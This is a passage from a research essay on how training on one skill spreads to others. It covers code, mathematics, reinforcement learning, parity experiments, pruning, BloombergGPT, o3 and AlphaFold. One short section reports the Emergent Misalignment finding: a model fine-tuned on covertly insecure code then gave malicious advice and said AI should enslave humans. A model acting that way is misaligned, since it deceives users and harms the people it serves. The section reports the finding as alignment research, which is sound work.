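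The results in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) seem to contradict the claim that code helps reasoning. The team trained models from scratch using a collection of about 10 trillion tokens, with and without standalone programs, and kept the total amount of training fixed. The models trained with code scored 14% lower on mathematics on average. Their scores were 47% lower on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but hardly different on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Mathematics data raised competitive programming scores by 37% on one benchmark and 11% on another, but lowered scores by 17% on a test of predicting what a program does.

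Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted as code. Aryabumi and colleagues included markup such as web pages and formatted documents, which contain a lot of ordinary writing. Zhao and colleagues removed only bare programs and kept material that mixes code with explanation, such as worked solutions to problems in science or finance. They argue that this mixed material, rather than code itself, improves reasoning. One of the earlier experiments fits their view. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 15% of the code-only training data with discussions and notebooks about code, reasoning improved by 6.3% and programming fell by 9.4%. But almost any ordinary language might have helped a model trained only on code.

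When Zhao and colleagues removed the programs, they filled the space with more of everything else, including mathematics. The model without code therefore had more mathematics to learn from. That could explain some or all of the other model's loss in mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that learning to program damages mathematical ability.

Their most useful result for steering came from changing the mathematics data. They trained a simple classifier to recognise text laid out like code, used it to pick out highly structured mathematics, and replaced some of the ordinary mathematics with it, without increasing the total. Mathematics scores rose by 18% on average, while programming scores fell by about 1%. School arithmetic also fell by 6%, so the gain was specific to harder problems. A developer can apparently advance one skill while keeping another nearly unchanged just by choosing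 better examples of the first.

Other studies also find that "code" is too broad a category to have one effect. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models of about a billion parameters trained with 25%, 35% or 45% code. A higher share of code correlated strongly with lower scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday physical situations (−0.94), but moderately with higher scores on a test of social reasoning (0.51). Because the study tested only three levels of code, these figures are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) examined fine-tuning and found that code of intermediate complexity improved reasoning the most, while some kinds of code made a model worse.

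### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Even when developers choose only mathematics problems for post-training, scores in other subjects can rise, especially if the method is reinforcement learning.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on mathematics problems alone. They trained one version by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated correct worked solutions from a larger model, and another by reinforcement learning, in which it was rewarded for correct final answers. The table shows the percentage each version got right on a selection of the paper's tests.

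| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

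Both versions improved greatly at mathematics and science. Reinforcement learning also raised the programming score by 11 points and lowered none of the other scores in the table, whereas imitation lowered three of them. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference in more than 20 models released by other developers. They suggest that imitation pulls a model towards another model's way of writing, while reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already produces. Their measurements support this, since the imitation-trained models drifted further from the original in both internal activity and word choice.

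A summary score from the same experiment exaggerates how much of the improvement is transfer. Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The planning score started at only 10.7%, so its rise to 65.4% counts as a gain of more than 500%. That one gain makes up nearly nine tenths of the total across the other reasoning tests for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Imitation training raised the planning score slightly more than reinforcement learning did. A base model has had little practice at answering in the format a test requires, so some of the rise probably comes from learning the format rather than from better planning.

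*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) illustrates how much answer format can affect scores. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it on ordinary mathematics problems. Its score rose from 13% to 55% after imitation, largely because it had learned to present its answers properly, and then to 65% after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the real transfer to this second stage.

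The experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base also lacks a control model trained equally on something other than mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supplies that comparison for smaller models. It applied reinforcement learning to ordinary chat requests, using a second model to score the answers, and mathematics and programming improved nearly as much as they did from training on mathematics. Much of what looks like transfer from mathematics to programming may therefore come from reinforcement learning on almost anything. Training with answer-checking transferred less well to open-ended writing, which it improved only up to a point.

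### Which subjects benefit

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six subjects under the same conditions in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. For each subject, they trained separate copies of two older Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 3,000 problems. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on other subjects. They improved little at logic puzzles, predicting the output of programs and answering questions about tables unless they were trained on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues think this is because the pretraining data contained far more mathematics, programming and science.

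As a result, models with the same starting point can differ sharply after training. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on AIME 2024 in its 32-billion-parameter version, while the model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six subjects scored 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5% and the six-subject model scored 45.2%. The test gives partial credit, so a score this close to zero may partly reflect badly formatted answers, but strong mathematics still did not bring usable performance on these puzzles.

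The difficulty of the training problems matters too. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics instead of a mixture of easy and hard, its AIME score rose by 5.9 points and its score on simple programming tasks fell by 9.2. Its score on harder ones barely changed.

These patterns don't hold for every model. In the earlier experiments, training on any other subject did little to improve scores on predicting program behaviour. But when Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the same six subjects in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, training on questions about tables raised those scores by 14.6 points. Training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0 points, and mathematics was among the subjects that helped others least. Researchers therefore have to measure transfer again for each base model.

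Yang and colleagues also use a way to predict transfer during training. A gradient is the list of adjustments that would change the model's error on a task fastest. If g_A and g_B are the gradients for tasks A and B, a small step of size η that reduces the error on A changes the error on B approximately as follows:

L_B(θ − ηg_A) ≈ L_B(θ) − η(g_A · g_B).

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L_B for its error on B. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on A also improves performance on B. If they are at right angles, performance on B stays the same, and if they point in opposing directions, it gets worse. Yang and colleagues favoured subjects whose gradients aligned with those of the others, and raised average accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points over other selection methods. A developer could try selecting examples that improve a wanted skill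 but whose gradients are at right angles to that of a hazardous one. But the approximation holds only for small steps, and the combined effect of thousands of steps could differ from what it predicts.

### Transfer between agentic tasks

There is much less evidence on tasks where a model uses tools over many steps. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that most open research trains models on one subject, usually programming or mathematics, and reports gains in that same subject.

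*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports broad gains from reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks built by experts. The model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code, was already strong at programming. After the training, its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 percentage points. The 20-point gain came from a set of only 20 very long software projects, of which the model completed five instead of one. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it scored 14.6 points above its published result.

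The researchers compared the model's attempts at the same tasks before and after training and concluded that it had gained little new knowledge but had learned "a way of finishing work". If they are right, the effects of agentic training are hard to confine to one subject, because persistence and checking results are useful in almost any long task. The same habits would presumably help someone who used the model to attack software, though these benchmarks did not measure that.

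### Drawing out a skill or adding one

Some of these differences make sense if reinforcement learning often draws out skills that the base model already has but seldom uses. Researchers investigate this by giving a model many attempts at a problem. If its chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time would usually look incapable if tested once, but it has a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. Training could raise its single-attempt success rate to 90% mainly by making it more likely to use a method it already had. But if the base model fails no matter how many times it tries and the trained model succeeds, training has probably added something new.

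Cheng and colleagues found that on AIME, the smaller base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, which suggests that training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent. The larger base model never caught up. On zebra puzzles, which the models had probably seen less often in pretraining, both trained versions could solve problems that their base models could not. Comparing models this way is imperfect because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so extra attempts help it less. Settings that restore some variety reduce this disadvantage.

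Cheng and colleagues also discuss experiments by others in which Qwen models improved at mathematics after training with random or even wrong rewards, or on a single example. Such training can hardly teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the skill. The effect was much weaker in other model families, which is a reason for caution about results from Qwen alone.

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a capability requires reliable success, so a model that goes from solving a problem 2% of the time to solving it 90% of the time has gained one, even if its method isn't new. But for steering, it matters a great deal whether the skill was already latent in the base model. If a hazardous skill is latent, harmless post-training might draw it out even if hazardous tasks are left out. If the skill has to come from post-training, leaving out its tasks could work. Most of these experiments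 used small models and ordinary academic tests, so they don't establish which case applies to any particular hazardous skill.

### Emergent misalignment is a different kind of spread

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour far outside the task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then sometimes answered questions unrelated to code with malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class.

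This is a change in propensity rather than a transfer of capability. GPT-4o could already write hostile or harmful answers, and the training made it more likely to do so unprompted. The control condition supports this interpretation, since exposure to flawed code alone did not produce the effect. A developer who trains a model for one task therefore has to test how it behaves on other tasks, even if its skills at them have not changed.

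## When a narrow skill needs broad training

One argument for broad training is that some narrow skills have prerequisites outside their own subject. If this were true of mathematics, a model trained only on mathematics would be poor at it. The clearest demonstration is in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), for which Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark built an artificial task with exactly known dependencies between skills.

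### The parity experiment

The parity of a string of bits (0s and 1s) is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 if it contains an even number. In the simplest version of the task, a network receives a random string and has to output the parity of the bits at a few fixed positions. It has to learn which positions count from examples with correct answers.

Michaud and colleagues gave one network several of these tasks. Each input begins with control bits, which indicate the task, followed by the task bits. Each control bit has its own set of positions among the task bits. If one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of the bits in its set, and if several are on, it is the parity of the bits in all their sets combined.

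Suppose the task bits are 101100110. Control bit A covers positions 1, 4 and 8, which hold 1, 1 and 1, so their parity is 1. Control bit B covers positions 2, 3 and 9, which hold 0, 1 and 0, so their parity is also 1. With both control bits on, the six positions contain four 1s, so the answer is 0. A network that already has the two simple answers can get the same result by taking the parity of 1 and 1 instead of all six bits.

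The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each of the four simple tasks required the parity of four task bits, and the composite task required the parity of all 16 bits used in the simple tasks. The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five tasks. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, and the successful networks typically needed fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples, even though it made up all of their training examples rather than a fifth.

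Parity is so hard to learn because partial solutions don't improve accuracy. A network that tracks 15 of the 16 correct positions still does no better than guessing, since the missing bit flips the answer half the time. Training relies on small improvements, and here there are almost none until the network has nearly the whole solution. The difficulty also grows very steeply with the number of positions. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64 and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, although training doesn't try these sets one by one. A network that has learned the four simple tasks only has to combine four values.

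The researchers think the networks compute the simple parities in their first hidden layer and combine them in the second. Networks with one hidden layer did learn more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to match the two-layer network's parameter count didn't help (16 of 40 succeeded). But even the one-layer networks trained with the simple tasks did far better than the deeper ones trained without them, so combining results across layers can't be the whole explanation.

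This is very strong evidence for a prerequisite, because when the researchers removed the simple tasks, the composite skill disappeared. But they warn that the task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know whether effects this strong occur in real subjects. Narrow training works in many domains. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a large collection of general text.

The training mixture was also broad only in a limited sense, since it contained just the composite task and its four components. The networks needed the components, but the experiment gives no reason to think that they would have benefited from unrelated tasks. If mathematics requires arithmetic, logic and the ability to read a problem, a developer has to teach all three but can still leave out hacking, unless mathematics requires that too. The prerequisite argument therefore supports broad training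 only to the extent that the wanted skill has many components, or that its components are unknown. The second condition may matter more in practice, because a developer who can't list the components of scientific reasoning may find it cheaper to train on everything than to discover by trial and error what can be left out.

### Skills that arrive independently

Two years earlier, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, had proposed a picture of learning in which prerequisites play no part. They suggested that a model's knowledge consists of many separate units, which they called quanta. A model either has a given unit or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the units are ranked by frequency, the share of examples that use unit k is

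p_k ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall. With α = 0.4, the value in their main toy experiment, the tenth unit is about 25 times rarer than the first. If learning each unit removes a similar amount of error wherever it applies, the avoidable error left after n units is proportional to n^−α. Average error then falls smoothly as training goes on, even though the model acquires each skill suddenly. Their toy experiment had 500 separate parity tasks, and the networks learned them roughly in order of frequency.

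The two pictures have opposite implications for a developer. Under the independent model, the time needed to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to the share of training examples that use it. A skill used in 1% of examples would then take about a hundredth as much training if the developer removed everything else. The developer could specialise, or leave out a hazardous skill, with almost no harm to the skills that remain. By the same reasoning, networks trained only on the composite task in the composite parity experiment should have learned it with a fifth as many examples, but none of them learned it.

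Neither set of toy experiments can show which picture fits real models, because the researchers decided in advance how the skills were related. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of independent skills. Once fitted to one parity skill, its equations could predict when a network would learn each of the others, partly because every input in the data belonged to exactly one skill. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) instead assumes that a model acquires an advanced skill only after it has all of that skill's prerequisites at the level below.

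A newer theory combines frequency with dependence. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, estimate the time needed to learn a skill q as

T_q ∝ κ_q(I) / p_q,

where p_q is again the share of examples that require the skill, and κ_q(I) is how hard it is to learn given the set I of skills the model already has. They give the example of a network learning to compute x⁸. Learning this directly may be very hard, but a network that has learned to square a number can do it by squaring three times. Learning to square lowers κ for x⁸ without changing how often x⁸ appears.

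Minniti and colleagues also found that the training data can change which skills come first. They trained networks on pairs of logical tasks in which the answer to one task (the "parent") could be used to compute the answer to the other (the "child"). When the child appeared 1.1 times as often as the parent, the networks learned the parent first. When it appeared five times as often, they learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct route that bypassed the parent. A skill that usually comes first is therefore not always a prerequisite, and a developer might be able to avoid an unwanted skill by giving the model many more examples of the one they want. This can work only if the direct route is short enough. It was too long for the 16-position parity, even when the composite task made up all of the training.

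### The order of learning in real language models

The best evidence on whether language models learn in a similar way comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*. They tested copies of open models, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, saved about every 20 billion tokens of pretraining. Their 91 tasks included simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running", and composites that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task.

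Models learned skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models. They learned copying early, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder combinations. Crystal, which was trained on a large amount of code, and Amber, which was trained mostly on ordinary language, had a correlation of 0.87. The agreement dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues measured progress relative to each model's own best score. They think this is because a weak model can get most of the way to its own low best score early in training.

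In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In the other 22, it emerged before at least one of them, which should not happen if the components are strict prerequisites. Some of these 22 may be measurement errors, because a model can have a skill and still fail a test of it when the prompt is awkward. All three cases in which a composite preceded both of its components involved the same simple task, giving the first letter of a word.

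The order in which skills appear can't by itself show that one requires another. Children usually learn to walk before they learn to read, but reading doesn't require walking. Aryabumi and colleagues came closest to testing this kind of requirement in language models. Their small models could still reason in ordinary language after training without any code, so such reasoning doesn't require programming skill at that scale.

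### Cutting a general model down

If a skill needs broad training, a developer could still train a general model and then remove the unwanted skills. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. The second half of *On the creation of narrow AI* uses three techniques to test whether this is the case.

Pruning means deleting parts of a network, such as neurons. To decide which to delete, Michaud and colleagues switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much the error on the wanted task changed, then deleted the neurons that mattered least. Distillation leaves the general model intact and trains a smaller network to reproduce its output probabilities. The third technique, a sparsity penalty, prepares a network for pruning by training it further on the wanted task while charging it for the connections it keeps. The researchers minimised

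L + λ Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²),

where L is the error on the wanted task, the θ_i are the weights, each group g contains all the weights attached to one neuron, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes whole groups towards zero unless the wanted task needs them, and the developer can then delete those neurons cheaply.

They first tried pruning on networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and a composite. They wanted to keep one composite and remove the other. After pruning as many neurons as they could without permanently losing the wanted skill, they briefly trained the network on the unwanted one. Some of the unwanted skill often came back. This training was too short to teach the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism behind it must have survived pruning. The result varied with the random starting point, and in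 some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill cleanly. When the researchers applied the sparsity penalty before pruning, they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

The two families of tasks didn't depend on each other, but ordinary training mixed them in the same neurons because nothing in it favored keeping them apart. A small change to the training separated them. But the networks were tiny, and the method may not work as well on a large language model, where thousands of skills may overlap.

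The researchers then compared the techniques on more realistic problems. One was to recognise only the even digits in a standard set of handwritten numerals, starting from a network that recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. To reach 97% accuracy, pruned networks needed less data than networks of the same size that were distilled or trained from scratch. Of these methods, only aggressive pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

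For language models, the narrow task was to predict text in Python files. The researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, then trained it further on Python to repair the damage. For comparison, they trained nine networks of different sizes from scratch, and others by distillation from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Pruning needed substantially less new data than either alternative to reach a given error at a given size. In one case, they removed half the neurons and 20% of the dimensions in the channel that carries information between layers. After 5,365 steps of further training, the model predicted Python as well as the original had, with an error of about 1.3 nats (a standard unit of prediction error). The sparsity penalty was less useful here than in the toy networks, because simple pruning followed by retraining seemed more efficient.

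Choosing which parts to prune hardly mattered. A model with the same number of parts removed at random reached an error of 1.301 at the same step. The researchers take this as a sign that Llama has no separate set of "Python neurons", or at least none that their method can find. That caveat is important because, to save computation, they estimated each part's importance instead of measuring it. The estimates were good for neurons (a correlation of 0.80 with the measured values, on a logarithmic scale) but nearly useless for the channel dimensions (0.05), so their selection of those dimensions was already close to random.

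The language-model experiment shows that a developer can make a smaller Python model by pruning, but not that the result is narrow, because Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned model only on Python. Given what happened in the parity networks, a test of its other skills would need to include some retraining on them, since a model could score low on a skill that is easy to restore. The same problem affects attempts to make models unlearn hazardous knowledge.

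Pruning is also limited as a way of steering progress because somebody must build the general model first. The savings in data don't account for the data Meta used to train Llama. A company could release a narrow, pruned model and keep the general one private, but the hazardous skills would already exist inside the company.

Whether strong narrow models are possible may depend on which of Epoch AI's two worlds, "contingent" or "deep", is closer to the truth. Michaud and colleagues suggest that if a model is a large collection of circuits, developers should in principle be able to extract the ones they need, but if competence comes from a single general algorithm, they might not be able to make a strong narrow model.

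### Specialised language models that general ones overtook

Companies have tried to build language models for particular professions, and general models have overtaken some of them. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters meant for financial work. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not built for finance. The table also includes BLOOM, an older general model with 176 billion parameters, and, for each task, the best small model in the comparison that other researchers had trained for that task. All scores are out of 100.

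| Task | BLOOM | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood of financial news | 50 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Mood towards a particular company or topic | 53.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 76.5 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 55.6 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 36.3 | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

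GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, with the widest margins in judging the sentiment of financial news and answering questions that require calculation. Specialised data evidently helped BloombergGPT, which beat BLOOM on all five tasks with less than a third as many parameters. But GPT-4 was a much better general model, and Li and colleagues suggest that its greater size may explain its advantage. Bloomberg had also trained BloombergGPT on a mixture of financial and general text, so it was not a purely narrow model.

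The small models in the last column are better evidence that narrow systems can compete. They won easily at classifying headlines and finding names, tasks with a fixed set of possible answers and plenty of labelled examples. But most of them began as general language models, such as BERT, which researchers then fine-tuned for one task. The exception, the name-finder, used a conditional random field, a much simpler statistical method with no pretrained language model. Narrow training was enough for this task when the training documents resembled the test documents. The name-finder scored 82.7 in that case, but only 17.2 when its training documents came from elsewhere.

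Competitive programming is a later example. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three OpenAI systems on Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests and rates the competitors. The general reasoning model o1 had a rating of 1673. OpenAI trained it further on programming problems, using reinforcement learning, to produce a specialised version called o1-ioi, which had a rating of 1807. Engineers then added a hand-built procedure that generated thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, and ranked the groups to decide which programs to submit. This raised the rating to 2214. The next general model, o3, reached 2724 without the procedure.

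The gap was similar on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 and o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 had developed some of the same techniques by itself during training. For example, it would write a slow but reliable program to check the answers of a faster one.

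The o3 result is weak evidence that general models beat specialised ones, though people often cite results like it as proof. o1-ioi started from o1, so it already had the general model's broad training. OpenAI had also given o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, so the comparison doesn't separate breadth from the amount of training, and o3's training hadn't neglected programming. The result shows that a hand-built procedure can become obsolete within one generation of models, but it gives little reason to think that o3 programmed better because it was also trained on history or medicine. A fair test would compare two models with equal training budgets, one trained on everything and the other only on programming and whatever programming requires.

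The hand-built approach also continued to work. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar procedure of generating, grouping and ranking programs, and reached the gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a general open-weight model. Their specialisation was all in how they used the model. Broad training came first and the narrow work was added afterwards, as with o1-ioi and the many theorem provers that developers fine-tune from general models.

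## AlphaFold and protein prediction without a language model

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold from scratch on proteins instead of adapting a general model. AlphaFold came close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments in predicting protein structures, a problem biologists had worked on for more than 50 years. It is the strongest case of a valuable scientific skill developed without the other skills that usually come with general-purpose training.

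### The task and its inputs

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that biologists call residues once they are in the chain. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports that experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

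AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of one protein, related sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, the known structures of a few similar proteins. It outputs the position of every atom except hydrogen.

The related sequences help because they contain evidence of which residues touch. Suppose residues 20 and 75 are far apart along the chain but press against each other in the folded protein. If a mutation makes residue 20 larger, the protein may keep working only if residue 75 becomes smaller. Across many species, the two positions then tend to change together. *Starting at Go*, a review of the field, explains that researchers had turned to such statistical clues by about 2010, as it became clear that calculating the physics directly would not reach atomic accuracy.

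### How AlphaFold 2 turns sequences into coordinates

The network keeps two tables of numbers. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues and comes to represent how the two relate in space. A stack of 48 processing blocks, called the Evoformer, updates both tables and passes information between them, so evidence that two positions evolve together can change the estimate of how close they are.

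Jumper and colleagues designed these blocks around a fact of geometry. For any three residues i, j and k, the distances must satisfy

d(i, j) ≤ d(i, k) + d(k, j).

If residue i is 5 units from residue k, and k is 6 units from residue j, then i and j can't be more than 11 units apart. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for each pair of residues using the other two sides of every triangle that contains the pair. This design makes such constraints easier to learn, though it doesn't force the entries to obey the inequality.

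A second part of the network, the structure module, treats each residue as a rigid object that can move and rotate freely. All the residues start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module shifts and turns them step by step into the protein's predicted shape. The network then feeds its results back through the same blocks for further passes. It also estimates how accurate its prediction is for each residue, so biologists know which parts to trust.

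### Accuracy

AlphaFold 2 proved itself in 2020 at the 14th Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP14). In this contest, held every two years, teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet made public, so nobody can train on the answers. One standard measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation,

r.m.s.d. = √((1/n) Σ ‖pᵢ − qᵢ‖²),

where pᵢ is the predicted position of atom i, qᵢ is its true position once the two structures lie on top of each other as closely as possible, and n is the number of atoms. For the backbone of the protein, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The next best method had an error of 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

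The result held up outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested the system on 3,144 protein chains that were published after the training cutoff and had no close match in the training data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms. Accuracy was substantially lower for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences and for those whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins.

### A small model by the standards of language models

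AlphaFold 2 has about 95 million parameters, according to *SimpleFold* (2025). GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, the year of CASP14, has 175 billion. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips. Epoch AI records that Meta used 16,384 much faster processors to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

AlphaFold 2 needs more computation than its parameter count suggests, because processing its table of residue pairs takes many operations. *SimpleFold* puts one pass through the network at about 31 trillion operations. Training on an example usually takes about three times as many operations as a single pass, and the first stage of training used about 10 million examples, so that stage took roughly 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Repeated passes and a later stage of fine-tuning would bring the total to perhaps a few times 10²¹.

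The table compares this estimate with figures for two language models and two later protein models. The language model figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), those for xTrimoPGLM from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, and those for ESM3 from its developer, EvolutionaryScale.

| Model | Trained mainly on | Parameters | Training operations |
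|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures and sequences | 95 million | A few × 10²¹ (rough estimate) |
| GPT-3 | Text | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein sequences | 100 billion | 6 × 10²³ |
| ESM3 (largest version) | Proteins | 98 billion | 10²⁴ |
| PaLM | Text | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 therefore took roughly 100 times as much computation as AlphaFold 2, and today's leading language models took far more. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models, finds that even the largest training runs in biology are about a hundredth the size of those at the frontier of general AI. It also concludes that data limits progress in biology more than compute does.

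Limits on training compute would therefore do little to control this kind of skill. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. AlphaFold 2 would have fallen well below even this lower threshold.

### AlphaFold 3 covers more of chemistry

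Proteins do much of their work by binding to other molecules. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the joint structure of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes two main changes from AlphaFold 2. A simpler set of blocks that relies much less on related sequences replaced the Evoformer, and a diffusion model, of the kind that generates images, replaced the structure module.

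To train the diffusion model, the team added random noise to the atoms' true positions and had the network recover the originals. Removing a little noise teaches the network how neighbouring atoms fit together, and removing a lot teaches it the overall shape. To make a prediction, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Because the network works directly on atoms, it no longer needs special rules for amino acids and can handle almost any molecule.

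AlphaFold 3 beat strong specialised methods in all but one category of structure. On a set of 428 proteins bound to small molecules, it greatly outperformed traditional docking software, even though that software received information from the solved structures. It also predicted single proteins better than its predecessor, so extending it to more kinds of molecule did not weaken its original skill. But the team changed both the architecture and the data at once, so we can't tell from this comparison whether training on the other molecules helped.

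Skills within one narrow model can also advance at different rates. During AlphaFold 3's training, some abilities peaked early and then declined, probably because the network had begun to memorise the few examples available, while others still needed more training. Abramson and colleagues responded by changing how often each kind of data appeared. Developers can evidently adjust the balance of skills during training, at least when each skill has its own data and test.

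AlphaFold 3 still predicts a single static structure, like those in its training data, not how a molecule moves. For one protein that is open when alone and closed when bound to a drug, the model predicted the closed form in both cases. It also sometimes predicts orderly structure in regions that have none, though it usually assigns these regions very low confidence.

### What AlphaFold separates, and what it leaves together

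AlphaFold shows that a model can make scientific predictions close to experimental accuracy without language, planning or general knowledge. It was not trained on text, and it outputs only predicted structures and estimates of their accuracy. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, AlphaFold 2's intermediate structures changed many times before settling. This resembles a search over arrangements of one molecule, but it doesn't involve choosing actions in the world.

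AlphaFold shows that predicting protein structures doesn't require general language ability. One success is enough to show this, however strongly skills correlate among chat models. But it doesn't mean that every scientific skill can be developed separately. Predicting a structure is a fixed mapping from one kind of input to one kind of output, whereas much of science consists of deciding what to measure and how to interpret a surprising result.

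AlphaFold did not separate skills within its own field either. Soon after the release of AlphaFold 2, researchers found that simple changes to its input let it predict how proteins bind to each other, although its developers had trained it on single chains. Others adapted it to predict which mutations disrupt human proteins. It also uses the same network for viral and human proteins. A developer who wanted structure prediction only for harmless proteins would face the bundling problem again on a smaller scale, which is one reason some makers of biological models exclude pathogen data.

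### What AlphaFold depended on

AlphaFold learned from experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories around the world have filled over decades and at great expense. By Epoch AI's count, the archive held about 213,000 entries, and it grew by only 6.5% between 2022 and 2023. Jumper and colleagues first had to train an early version of the network on experimental structures, then used it to predict about 356,000 more. They trained the final version on a mixture of both, with three quarters of the examples coming from the predictions.

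The field also agreed on how to measure success. CASP gave every team the same blind test, and a computer could measure how far each prediction was from the experimentally determined structure. Few scientific questions have both an archive of answers and an accepted score.

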